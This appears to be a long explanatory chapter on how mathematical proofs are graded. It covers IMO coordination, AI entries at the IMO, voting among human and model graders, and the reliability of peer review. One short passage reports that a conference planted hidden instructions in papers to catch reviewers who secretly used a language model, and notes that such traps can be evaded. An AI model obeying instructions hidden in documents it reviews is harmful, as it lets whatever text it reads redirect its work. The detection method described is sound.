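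None of these studies measures exactly how much each cause contributes to the disagreement, but missed errors seem to explain little of it. In Weber's study, every mathematician caught the false claim and saw what the proof about 3 had left out. Different standards and different assumptions about the author explain more. Some readers are also unable to check a step, as when half of Weber's group could not tell whether one step was valid in a correct, published proof about perfect numbers. All of these arguments were short, however. Missed errors probably matter more in a forty-page paper, where a referee has many more chances to overlook one.

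### Why readers trust a competent author

A reader who gives an author the benefit of the doubt infers that the author could fill the gap if asked, and so the missing step is probably true. This is often reasonable when the author is an experienced mathematician. Experts tend to leave out the steps they find easy, and they risk embarrassment if a theorem turns out to be false. The part of the proof they did write is also evidence that they understand the rest. One mathematician interviewed by Davies and colleagues defended a student's jump from "*n*² is even" to "*n* is even" on these grounds, saying that the author "wouldn't say it without understanding it".

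The plan of a proof also helps a reader judge a gap. Seven of Weber's eight mathematicians checked the overall structure of an argument before checking its lines. If the plan is sound, a reader can often work out what a missing step has to do and find another way to do it. The number theorist Andrew Granville discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians repaired because the plan was robust, but also accepted proofs that turned out to be fundamentally wrong, so readers can be mistaken to trust a good author and a good plan.

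### Does the inference hold for an AI author?

The inference that an author could prove a skipped step is less reliable for AI systems, even very capable ones. It assumes that authors skip the steps they find easy, but a language model can fluently assert a step it cannot prove. When a model presents nearly every attempt as a solution, as the models Petrov and colleagues tested did, a missing justification may mean that the model had none.

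A little direct evidence for this comes from *Failure Modes of Large Language Models*, which describes AI-written proofs whose faults lie in a few unjustified claims that the rest of the argument depends on. The paper audits eight proofs by one kind of model and blames every failure on "premise smuggling", which roughly means treating something unproved as given. Eight failures are too few to generalise from, and they don't show how often the gaps in successful AI proofs are harmless.

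Readers may also get less help from the plan of an AI-written proof. In *Beauty Is a Trap?*, Orzel reports a talk by a mathematician who had set a problem for First Proof, a test of AI systems on research questions. The mathematician accepted an AI-written proof as correct but described it as a series of valid steps without a coherent overall story. If a proof like that had a gap, a reader would find it harder to guess what the missing step was for. This is one person's reaction to one proof, and other AI-written proofs may be easier to follow.

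An AI system could in principle earn trust through a track record. Suppose graders check 50 randomly chosen steps that a system left unjustified, and all 50 are true. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 5.8% at the 95% confidence level, because a system with that rate would pass such a check one time in twenty. At that rate, a proof with ten such gaps would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one false step, if failures were independent. A human author's reputation is seldom measured this carefully, but a referee can usually consider many years of work. An AI system's record may stop being a good guide when the developer releases a new version or when users give it harder problems.

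AI-written proofs often look like professional work, so a grader may read them too charitably, as if a colleague had written them. When Davies and colleagues changed only what they told people about a proof's author and setting, most people changed their judgement of the proof. A grader who knows that an AI system wrote a proof may instead reject routine omissions that any expert could fill.

The safest approach is to apply Andersen's test to the text, regardless of what the author could probably do. A gap is minor if an expert in the area can fill it without finding a new idea. Otherwise, it counts against the proof. First Proof draws a similar distinction between minor and major revisions. Lean requires authors to mark an unfinished step with a placeholder, so readers don't have to guess whether there is one.

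A grader can also ask the AI system to fill the gap, which is much quicker than writing to a human author. The answer needs checking too, since it may contain another gap. If the goal is to establish a theorem, a correct answer can be used whether or not the system had worked out the step beforehand. But it should not raise the mark for the original attempt, just as a student cannot add a missing lemma after handing in the script.

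## How are disagreements between graders settled?

Two competent graders can give the same proof different marks, either because their standards differ or because one of them missed an error. To settle on a single mark, they can average their marks, vote, talk until they agree, or let someone else decide. The IMO relies mostly on talking, in a process called coordination, and brings in more senior people only when talking fails.

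### How IMO coordination works

Under the IMO's *Regulations*, the chief coordinator oversees the writing of the marking schemes, and the jury, made up of the team leaders and a chair, approves them before the contest. After the contest, the leaders (helped by their deputies) and the coordinators mark the solutions independently, and both must follow the approved scheme.

Two coordinators then usually meet with the leader and deputy. If they agree on a score, they sign a form. If they don't, they take the dispute to the problem captain and then to the chief coordinator. If the leader still disagrees, the chief coordinator recommends a score to the jury, which decides by a simple majority.

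The host country supplies the coordinators at the IMO, so for that country's students, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem take the coordinators' place, with help from the problem captain.

At the 2024 IMO, vEnhance helped write the marking scheme for a problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters. The coordinators all tried the problem before drafting the scheme, and the first draft took most of a day. Unlike USEMO captains, IMO coordinators can't test a draft on real papers, because the jury has to approve the scheme before anyone sits the exam. To work around this, they classified every strategy with the optimal number of moves, so they knew roughly what any correct solution would look like.

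They could not do this as completely for his problem in 2025. The coordinators spent a lot of time arguing about a deduction that, as far as he remembers, no script needed, but they had not planned for a student whose final answer was slightly too low because of a small, fixable slip.

The scripts for the snail problem arrived in the afternoon and meetings with team leaders began the next morning, so vEnhance read from about 3 p.m. until 1 a.m. Most scripts were worth 0, 1 or 7 points. In several meetings he explained to leaders what two one-point items in the marking scheme meant. The chief coordinator said that no dispute at the 2024 contest came close to needing a jury vote. In 2025 the scheme was harsh, and vEnhance several times called over the problem captain to tell a leader that it really was that strict.

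### How an appeal works

The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) follows the same steps up to the chief coordinator, but then sends the dispute to a committee of seven leaders. Under EGMO's *Guidelines for the Appeal Committee*, the team's leader and the coordinators each explain their view and suggest a mark. The team's leader also translates the relevant parts of the solution into English. The committee decides, and the chair breaks any tie. A member involved in bringing the appeal leaves the committee for that case and acts only as a leader.

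The committee has to follow the marking scheme. If the scheme deducts a point for using a certain fact without proof, a leader can't win the point back by arguing that the fact is too well known to need one. The committee can restore the point if the student did prove the fact but the coordinators misread the line. It can change the scheme only in a special situation, with the approval of both the chair of the jury and the chief coordinator. These limits protect students who left out the same proof but whose leaders did not appeal.

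### The advocate, the captain and the confidential scheme

vEnhance says the process is much friendlier than coordinators' joke that it is an "organized fight", with leaders as defence attorneys and coordinators as prosecutors. A leader has at most six students and can usually read their language, while vEnhance had about a hundred scripts to read in 2025, in at least eight languages. The leader is therefore more likely to notice a correct idea in a messy solution, which helps prevent false fails.

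An advocate does less to prevent false passes, because a leader gains nothing by pointing out an error that the coordinators missed. The regulations require leaders to seek scores consistent with the scheme, but the contest relies on leaders' honesty to report such errors.

The problem captain keeps the marking consistent between teams. Coordinators at different tables mark the same problem, so a persuasive leader at one table could win a point that students at another table lost for the same omission. Disputes from every table go to the captain, who can decide the same question the same way each time.

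The marking scheme limits what either side can argue for. The leaders approve it before any student has written a solution, so they can't adjust it to suit a particular one. They also are not allowed to contact their students until the second exam is over, which stops students from tailoring their solutions to the scheme. But because the scheme stays confidential, outsiders can't check whether the graders followed it.

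### AI entries at the 2025 IMO

AI systems can't enter the IMO as contestants, so companies run them on the problems and find someone to mark the solutions. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42, according to the journalist Richard Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The two companies got their marks in different ways.

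Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that IMO coordinators and experts had officially graded and certified his company's results, according to the blogger Simon Willison. OpenAI arranged its own grading. Three former IMO medallists independently graded each proof, according to Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher quoted in The Himalaya Times (2025). Former medallists know the contest's standards well, but OpenAI chose these graders, and they were not working with the problem captains.

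One coordinator complained online that company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to assess AI solutions on the spot. The coordinator argued that this was nothing like coordination, where a mark depends on the confidential scheme, the leaders' input, and discussion with other coordinators and the captain. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by someone who attended, similarly calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of coordinators is very different from marking through channels that all the officials have endorsed.

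These critics object to the procedure but don't identify any wrong proofs. A coordinator working alone will probably give a clean, complete solution the same 7 it would get through coordination. The procedure matters more for an unusual solution or one with a small gap, where that coordinator has to guess how the captain would rule.

Even a proper mark covers only the solution the company submitted. IMO president Gregor Dolinar said that the organisation "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results, including the amount of computing power used, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. The article says that AI systems often generate several solutions and pick the best, as if several students had worked separately and handed in only the strongest script. Companies can also choose not to publish a bad result, whereas the IMO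 publishes students' scores even when they are zero.

### Who graded the AI solutions in 2026?

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 problems. Only seven of the 666 students did as well. According to Xiaohongshu, quoted in GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report, companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit, without human help. The company said it sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

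The most direct evidence from the IMO is a statement by Dolinar, quoted in 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026). He congratulates Huawei and confirms that its solutions "achieved a perfect score of 42 points". The article adds that Huawei took part at the IMO's official invitation. 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026) describes Xiaohongshu's score as officially certified by the IMO.

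The IMO's president endorsed Huawei's score, and according to Xiaohongshu, the organisers graded its solutions too. None of these statements identifies the graders or specifies whether they used the jury's marking schemes, marked independently before comparing scores, or heard arguments from the companies. The IMO's regulations for 2026 don't mention AI entries. The scores can therefore fairly be called official, but there is no good evidence that they came from coordination.

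These details would matter more for a lower score. A system gets 42 only if the graders accept all six solutions as complete, so nobody has to decide how much partial credit to give an unfinished solution. The graders could still have overlooked a gap in one of the proofs.

According to the same Agence France-Presse report, an investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four other AI models and said that all of them scored 42. The report doesn't say who marked their solutions. His results may be right, but there is much less evidence for them than for Huawei's mark.

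Grading AI entries also gives the IMO a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI is a "Diamond sponsor" of the IMO Association and gave the 2026 gold medallists a year of ChatGPT Pro, according to IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*. There is no sign that sponsorship has affected any marks. But while the IMO doesn't let the host country's coordinators handle the host's scripts, its regulations contain no similar precaution for sponsors.

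### Majority or unanimity?

A company that hires three graders has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose each grader passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If *p* is the chance that one grader passes a proof, then

$$P(\text{all three pass}) = p^3, \qquad P(\text{at least two pass}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Putting in *p* = 0.9 for correct proofs and *p* = 0.1 for wrong ones gives these results:

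| Rule | Correct proofs that pass | Wrong proofs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 90% | 10% |
| At least one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

A majority vote reduces both kinds of mistake. Unanimity almost eliminates false passes, but it rejects more than a quarter of the correct proofs.

Whether majority voting or unanimity works better depends on how rare correct proofs are. In the earlier example of a thousand attempts with ten correct proofs, a majority vote passes about 10 correct proofs and 28 wrong ones, so roughly three in four of the proofs it passes are wrong. Unanimity passes about 7 correct and 1 wrong. If a strict check comes later, it may make sense to pass any proof that at least one grader accepts, since this loses almost no correct proofs.

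All of this assumes that the graders make different mistakes. If they always make the same ones, three graders are no better than one, and every rule gives 90% and 10%. Even a little overlap does a lot of damage to unanimity. Suppose that on a random fifth of the proofs all three graders give the same verdict, which is wrong 10% of the time, and that they judge the rest independently. The share of wrong proofs that pass unanimously is then

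$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 0.1\% \approx 2.1\%$$

That is about twenty times the rate for fully independent graders.

### What double grading can't detect

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often human graders disagree about AI-written proofs. Thirteen graders, all former IMO participants or finalists in their country's selection, marked 5,062 proofs by six language models as correct or incorrect and wrote a short reason for each verdict. About a tenth of the proofs each got verdicts from two graders, who agreed 90.4% of the time.

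The researchers used this figure to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their mistakes are independent and equally common, the error rate *p* satisfies

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

which gives *p* ≈ 5%.

This estimate depends heavily on the graders making mistakes independently. In every disagreement, exactly one grader is wrong, so disagreements on 9.6% of proofs contribute 4.8 percentage points to the average error rate. Proofs that both graders get wrong also raise that rate, but comparing their verdicts can't reveal them. If mistakes are independent, these proofs add only about 0.3 points. If both graders missed the same error in 5% of proofs, their average error rate would be 9.8%, and they would still agree on 90.4% of proofs.

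The graders could have made the same mistakes because they worked from the same reference solutions, where these existed. After several hundred proofs, they also saw summaries in which a language model, o4-mini, pointed out possible faults without giving a verdict. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts, so the summaries don't seem to have swayed the graders towards those verdicts. But two graders who rely on the same list of faults could both miss a fault that is not on it.

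Graders could also abstain, or label a verdict "uncertain" in borderline cases, but they used the label for fewer than 3% of proofs. If it was about as common among the double-graded proofs, less than a third of the disagreements could have involved an uncertain verdict. So graders were often sure of verdicts that a colleague disputed.

When one experienced grader reviewed the disagreements, most came from an error that one person had overlooked, and someone who hasn't noticed an error has no reason to feel uncertain. In the earlier studies of mathematicians judging short arguments, different standards explained more of the disagreement than missed errors did. Dekoninck and colleagues had removed much of that difference in advance by defining which omissions were acceptable. They refined these instructions after a trial in which two people graded about a third of 300 proofs. Even with clear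 instructions, graders can still overlook errors.

### Asking one model five times

The same researchers had language models judge 292 of the proofs, both in single runs and by majority vote over five runs. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time on single runs and 90.8% by majority. If its five runs had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right about 99% of the time. Across thirteen models, voting changed agreement by between −0.8 and +4.4 percentage points. A model that misreads a proof once will often misread it the same way again, and voting doesn't correct repeated mistakes.

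A grader can also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the proof. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models grade both their own proofs and other models' proofs, and three were less accurate on their own. o3 graded about 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with at least 84% of the proofs from each other model. A panel that includes the model that wrote the proof therefore has fewer independent opinions than it seems to.

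### Three cheap models on a panel

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested whether a panel grades better when its models differ. Three inexpensive models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, each graded 1,000 solutions to olympiad-style problems by comparing them with a reference solution. Human experts had already marked the solutions out of 7, and 341 scored 6 or more, which counted as a pass. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

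| Rule | False passes | False fails | Agreement with human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 63 | 64 | 87.3% |
| Majority of three | 107 | 30 | 86.3% |
| All three | 45 | 76 | 87.9% |

A majority vote did no better than DeepSeek alone, although Grayzel had expected it to be the safest choice. The other two models were more lenient, so they could outvote DeepSeek when it correctly rejected a proof. Requiring all three models to pass a proof more than halved the false passes compared with a majority vote, but it also rejected 46 more of the solutions that humans had passed.

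Requiring all three models to pass a solution would have produced far fewer false passes if their mistakes had been independent. Of the 659 solutions that humans failed, DeepSeek passed about 10%, GPT-OSS 18% and Gemma 28%. Multiplying these rates predicts about 3 unanimous false passes, but there were 45.

The marking scale is part of the explanation. The models could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and 32 of the 45 solutions had a human mark of 4 or 5. A mostly correct proof with a real flaw had to get either a 1 or a 6, and a 6 was a pass. The three models often made the same choice. The other 13 false passes are harder to explain this way, and they alone are about four times the total that independent mistakes would predict.

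When a solution passes only if every grader passes it, adding a lenient grader changes very few verdicts. On 999 of the 1,000 solutions, requiring passes from DeepSeek and GPT-OSS gave the same verdict as requiring passes from all three graders, because Gemma passed almost everything that the other two both passed.

Running one model several times helped in some cases. In a sample of 200 solutions, GPT-OSS agreed with the humans 85.1% of the time on average. When Grayzel passed a solution only if all three runs passed it, agreement rose to 88.8%. GPT-OSS tends to pass too many solutions, and some of its false passes appeared in only one or two of the three runs. Using the majority verdict of the three runs did not improve agreement.

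Grayzel noticed the advantage of unanimity only during the analysis, so he predicted that it would beat the other rules on 600 solutions he had not yet examined. Unanimity instead tied with majority at 87.3% agreement, but it again produced fewer false passes and more false fails. The same trade-off appeared on 435 proofs from another collection, so it looks dependable. The ranking of individual models does not look dependable, because Gemma was the worst of the three on the first collection and the best on the second.

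Grading 200 solutions also cost much less with the three-model panel ($1.73) than with Claude Opus 4.7 ($32.45). On that sample, the panel's majority vote agreed with the human verdict as often as Opus did.

### What happens to the disagreement?

Averaging works well when graders make small, independent errors in both directions. Suppose each grader's error has variance σ², and any two graders' errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average of *n* marks then has variance

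$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If a grader's typical error (one standard deviation) is 1 point, averaging the scores of three independent graders reduces it to 0.58 points. If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three scores reduces it only to 0.82 points, and no number of graders can reduce it below 0.71. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that all the graders share.

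An average also hides the disagreement. Marks of 1 and 7 average 4, as do two marks of 4. But a 1 and a 7 probably mean that one grader has missed something important, while two 4s mean that both graders think the solution is one of the rare ones in the middle of the scale. Anyone who reports an average should therefore report the separate marks too.

A vote shows how many graders took each side but ignores their reasons, so two graders who overlooked a counterexample will outvote the one who found it. When the task is to choose the best of several proofs, graders can vote on pairs instead of scoring each proof alone. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then choose one. Scoring the proofs separately raised the share of chosen proofs that were correct from 26% to 36%, while comparing them in pairs raised it to 47%. But comparing proofs in pairs always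 produces a winner, even when all eight are wrong.

A grader who overlooked an error can usually recognise it when someone points it out, so discussion should resolve many of the disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus. But a confident or senior grader can also talk others out of a correct mark, which is a good reason to have graders mark independently before they meet, as the IMO does. The IMO's published scores don't show which ones were disputed. A researcher who wants to know how reliable the marking is should keep the original marks as well as the agreed ones.

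Adjudication means asking another person or model to decide the disputed cases. It works best when the adjudicator can see why the graders disagree, as in an EGMO appeal. Grayzel instead had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, grade 40 of the solutions on which the unanimous panel and the humans had disagreed, without showing it either side's marks. It agreed with the humans on 22 and with the panel on 18. Its decisions often depended on a single question of standards, such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proof, which a marking scheme would settle better than a more capable grader.

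Adjudication can save a lot of work. If two of the independent graders from the earlier example read every proof and the third reads only the ones they disagree on, the results are the same as a majority vote of all three. The third grader then reads only 18% of the proofs.

Even an adjudicator who never made a mistake would miss some wrong proofs, because two graders who both accept a wrong proof never send it to the adjudicator. With such an adjudicator, 99% of correct proofs would pass, but so would 1% of wrong ones. Among a thousand attempts with ten correct proofs, about half of the proofs that passed would still be wrong. To catch these mistakes, someone has to recheck proofs on which the graders agreed.

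## How reliable is peer review?

Referees rarely have a marking scheme and, unlike IMO coordinators, they don't have to agree on a score. They send their opinions to an editor or a conference chair, who decides. People who call peer review unreliable may mean that referees disagree about the same paper, or that they miss errors. Researchers have measured both, though mostly outside mathematics.

### Two committees for the same papers

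In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a random tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who chaired the programme in 2014, describe the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, which the 2021 chairs ran on a larger scale. In 2021, neither committee knew that the other was also reviewing the paper.

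| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The last row shows how often the two committees would disagree if each accepted papers at random at its usual rate. For a rate *p*, they would disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of papers, or 35.1% at the 2021 rate of 22.7%. For accept-or-reject verdicts, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 minus the ratio of actual to random disagreement, which gives about 0.31 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021.

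The overall disagreement rates look low because both committees rejected most submissions. But in both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 committees also chose a few papers to feature prominently at the conference. One chose 29 and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That is 8% less disagreement than random choices would have produced.

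The 2021 figure also counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate rises to 26.6%. Some authors responded only to the more favorable set of reviews, which may have skewed the result too.

Senior committee members gave feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of their answers, they called the paper borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they conceded that the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The chairs found flaws they considered fatal in four papers that one committee had accepted, and rejected them.

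Much of the disagreement comes from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into what all reviewers of the paper shared, how generous the reviewer generally was, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. But reviewers were scoring novelty as well as rigour, so they might agree more about whether a proof is correct.

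In a simulation based on these figures, with three reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted about 63% of the first committee's choices. The real overlap in 2014 was about 50%, but the small sample could explain the difference. Chance is a less convincing explanation for 2021, when the overlap was again about 50% among more than four times as many accepted papers. Reviewers' opinions may have varied more that year, or discussion within each committee may have led its members to make the same mistakes.

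Duplicate reviewing added about 10% to the committee's workload in 2021. *The Review Lottery* (2026) avoids this extra work by simulating a second committee from ordinary reviews at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. With three reviewers per committee, its simulation for 2021 matches the 23.0% that NeurIPS measured.

Journal reviewers don't agree much either. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, which means that differences between manuscripts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in ratings. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers would agree 60% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree about 67% of the time. These figures compare individual reviewers, so they should be lower than figures for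 whole committees. Larger studies found less agreement, which suggests that small studies may have been easier to publish when they found high agreement.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that the choice of statistic makes reviewing look worse than it is. Kappa can be low when most verdicts are the same, as it was for the twenty worthless proofs in the earlier example. Reviewers at the German journal it studied agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection.

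Asking reviewers more specific questions may not make peer review reliable. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, reviewers of 107 manuscripts answered a fixed list of questions. They agreed least on the questions closest to correctness, where they at least partly agreed 53% of the time on whether the data supported the interpretation and 52% of the time on the statistics, compared with 72% on the manuscript's structure and flow.

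### How many planted errors do reviewers find?

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues published an experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They took a paper that the journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 sent reports. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight. Smith, who edited the journal, reports in *Peer review* (1997) that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. Reviewers did no better when they didn't know who the authors were or when they had to sign their reports.

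Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) describe a larger test in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of them.

These counts may understate what reviewers could have found, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer in the eight-error test recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look for more if the editors wanted.

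But that can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers who did not reject Schroter and colleagues' papers found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often noticed the error of assigning patients to treatments in a biased way. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

A reviewer can miss most of the errors in a paper and still reach the right verdict. Someone with a 30% chance of noticing each of nine independent errors has a 96% chance of noticing at least one. But if a proof's only error is one false lemma, the same reviewer would miss it 70% of the time, and three such reviewers working independently would all miss it 34% of the time. Three real reviewers would probably all miss it more often, since reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

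Training reviewers helped only briefly. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) gave some reviewers a workshop and others a self-taught course. The two trained groups then found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, against 2.13 for an untrained group. Six months later, there was no sign of a benefit. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials and found no effect of training on the quality of reviewers' reports, though the trials' results varied a lot.

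### What mathematics referees check

Most evidence about refereeing in mathematics comes from what referees and editors say they do. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove surveyed 13 editors, and only half expected referees to check every detail of a proof. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average, although some had spent 50 hours or more on one.

Referees usually begin with the outline of the argument and then turn to the step they expect to be hardest. One interviewee who already knew a problem well could open a 70-page paper at page 37, because "this is where the action has to be". Referees also check other passages if something looks suspicious, such as a theorem that seems too strong, a method that seems too weak to prove it, or a sudden drop in detail.

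A referee may not check a passage that looks plausible. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully but "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

Referees who trust an author's record may still look more closely when the author moves into an unfamiliar area. A bad record can also matter, because an expert who gives an editor a first opinion of a paper may warn that its author has made mistakes before.

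Referees rarely find an error that invalidates a result. More often they get stuck on a step and ask the author to explain it, without knowing whether the proof is flawed or they have misunderstood it. One referee objected to a proof in the first round, then wrote in the second that the result seemed straightforward. Another mathematician and a colleague spent several weeks on a paper they both thought was wrong, without finding the mistake.

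### A wrong proof that lasted eleven years

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. He set aside a country with at most five neighbours, which every map has, and coloured the rest. If the neighbours already used all four colours when he put the country back, he freed one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of countries.

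When a country had five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two colour swaps. Either swap is safe by itself, but making both can give two neighbouring countries the same colour. Percy Heawood, who was studying the problem himself, published a map in 1890 on which Kempe's method fails this way. He also used the sound part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

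Kempe's theorem was true and most of his plan worked, so a reader who judged the proof by its plausibility had little reason to suspect the faulty step. This one case doesn't show how often referees miss errors today, but mathematicians still tend to find errors in published proofs as Heawood did, by working on the same problem or trying to use the result. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees realised that a PhD student's result could not be true. The student had checked every calculation but had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

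Authors often find their own errors too. One interviewee had a paper accepted by *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, and then found a serious mistake while checking the typeset pages. The referee had missed it, and the author withdrew the paper.

### Selection, improvement and later use

Defenders of peer review can accept all this, because they expect review to select and improve papers, not to guarantee that they are correct. In their view, other mathematicians settle correctness later by using the results.

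Reviewers for the 2014 NeurIPS conference seem to have been able to recognise weak papers but not to rank good ones by their later influence. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the rejected papers and found that those with higher review scores tended to have more citations. They found no such link among 414 accepted papers. However, citations don't measure correctness, because people may cite a wrong paper often.

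The refereeing of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how review can improve a paper. Nick Katz, one of the referees, kept emailing Wiles questions, and Wiles could easily answer most of them. One exposed a fundamental flaw that Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. Wiles and Richard Taylor later repaired the flaw.

Some mathematicians argue that journals could do without peer review. They say that if a result matters, someone will use it and find any mistake, and that a mistake in a paper nobody reads does no harm. Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees disagreed. They trusted published papers more than preprints, and some journals won't accept a paper that relies on unpublished results.

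Using a result in later work is a good test of it if many people need it, but that test can take years. It helps little when someone has to score a thousand AI-written arguments this week, most of which nobody will ever build on.

### AI reviewers at large conferences

For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one AI-written review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for less than a dollar per paper. Each review was clearly labelled as AI-written and gave no score, and the system replaced no human reviewers.

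Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, while 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Responding was voluntary, and people may have rated a review highly because it seemed thorough, even if it was wrong.

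Biswas and colleagues therefore also ran a planted-error test. A language model made 783 damaging changes to published papers, and the system reviewed each altered version. It found 64% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for a model that wrote a review from a single prompt. For correctness errors, such as mathematical mistakes, the rates were 76% and 61%. Another model judged whether each review had identified the planted error.

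The *BMJ* reviewers' rate of about 30% can't be fairly compared with the AAAI system's, because the papers and errors were different and no humans took the AAAI test. The test also didn't count false alarms, so a reviewer who complained about everything could have scored well. Some errors were found but not reported. A stage of the system that looked only at a paper's significance found 53% of the errors of that kind, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

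ICLR has tried using AI to improve human reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which a model commented privately on more than 20,000 reviews. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the comments. The organisers mainly wanted to make reviews less vague, but a reviewer can be more specific without finding more errors.

Some reviewers use AI after promising not to. At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, the organisers identified 795 such reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. The organisers caught them with instructions hidden in the papers. A careful reviewer could get around these, so the real number is probably higher.

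An editor with two reports may therefore have two outputs from the same model rather than two independent readings. Cortes and Lawrence point out that when errors are unavoidable, varied errors can be useful because they stop reviewers from always rejecting the same kind of good paper. A conference that used one AI system to decide on every paper would lose that protection.

### Which habits suit an AI author?

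Some of what referees do depends only on the mathematics, so it should also work for AI-written proofs. A grader can ask whether the method is strong enough to prove the conclusion. The grader can also check the hardest step first and question the model about it, as Katz questioned Wiles.

It also helps to judge correctness separately from importance. According to another article by Greiffenhagen, top mathematics journals already do this by asking senior experts for a quick opinion on a paper's importance before anyone checks the proof. Someone checking only whether an AI system's argument is sound can ignore importance, which should remove a good deal of disagreement. Dekoninck and colleagues' graders judged only correctness and agreed on about 90% of AI-written proofs, while the NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed on 77% of papers. But the proofs were much shorter than the NeurIPS papers,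 and neither figure is corrected for chance.

Planted errors are a good way to test a grader of AI proofs. Each test proof should contain only one error, because a grader can reject a proof with nine errors after noticing any one of them. The test should also include correct proofs, to measure how often the grader rejects them.

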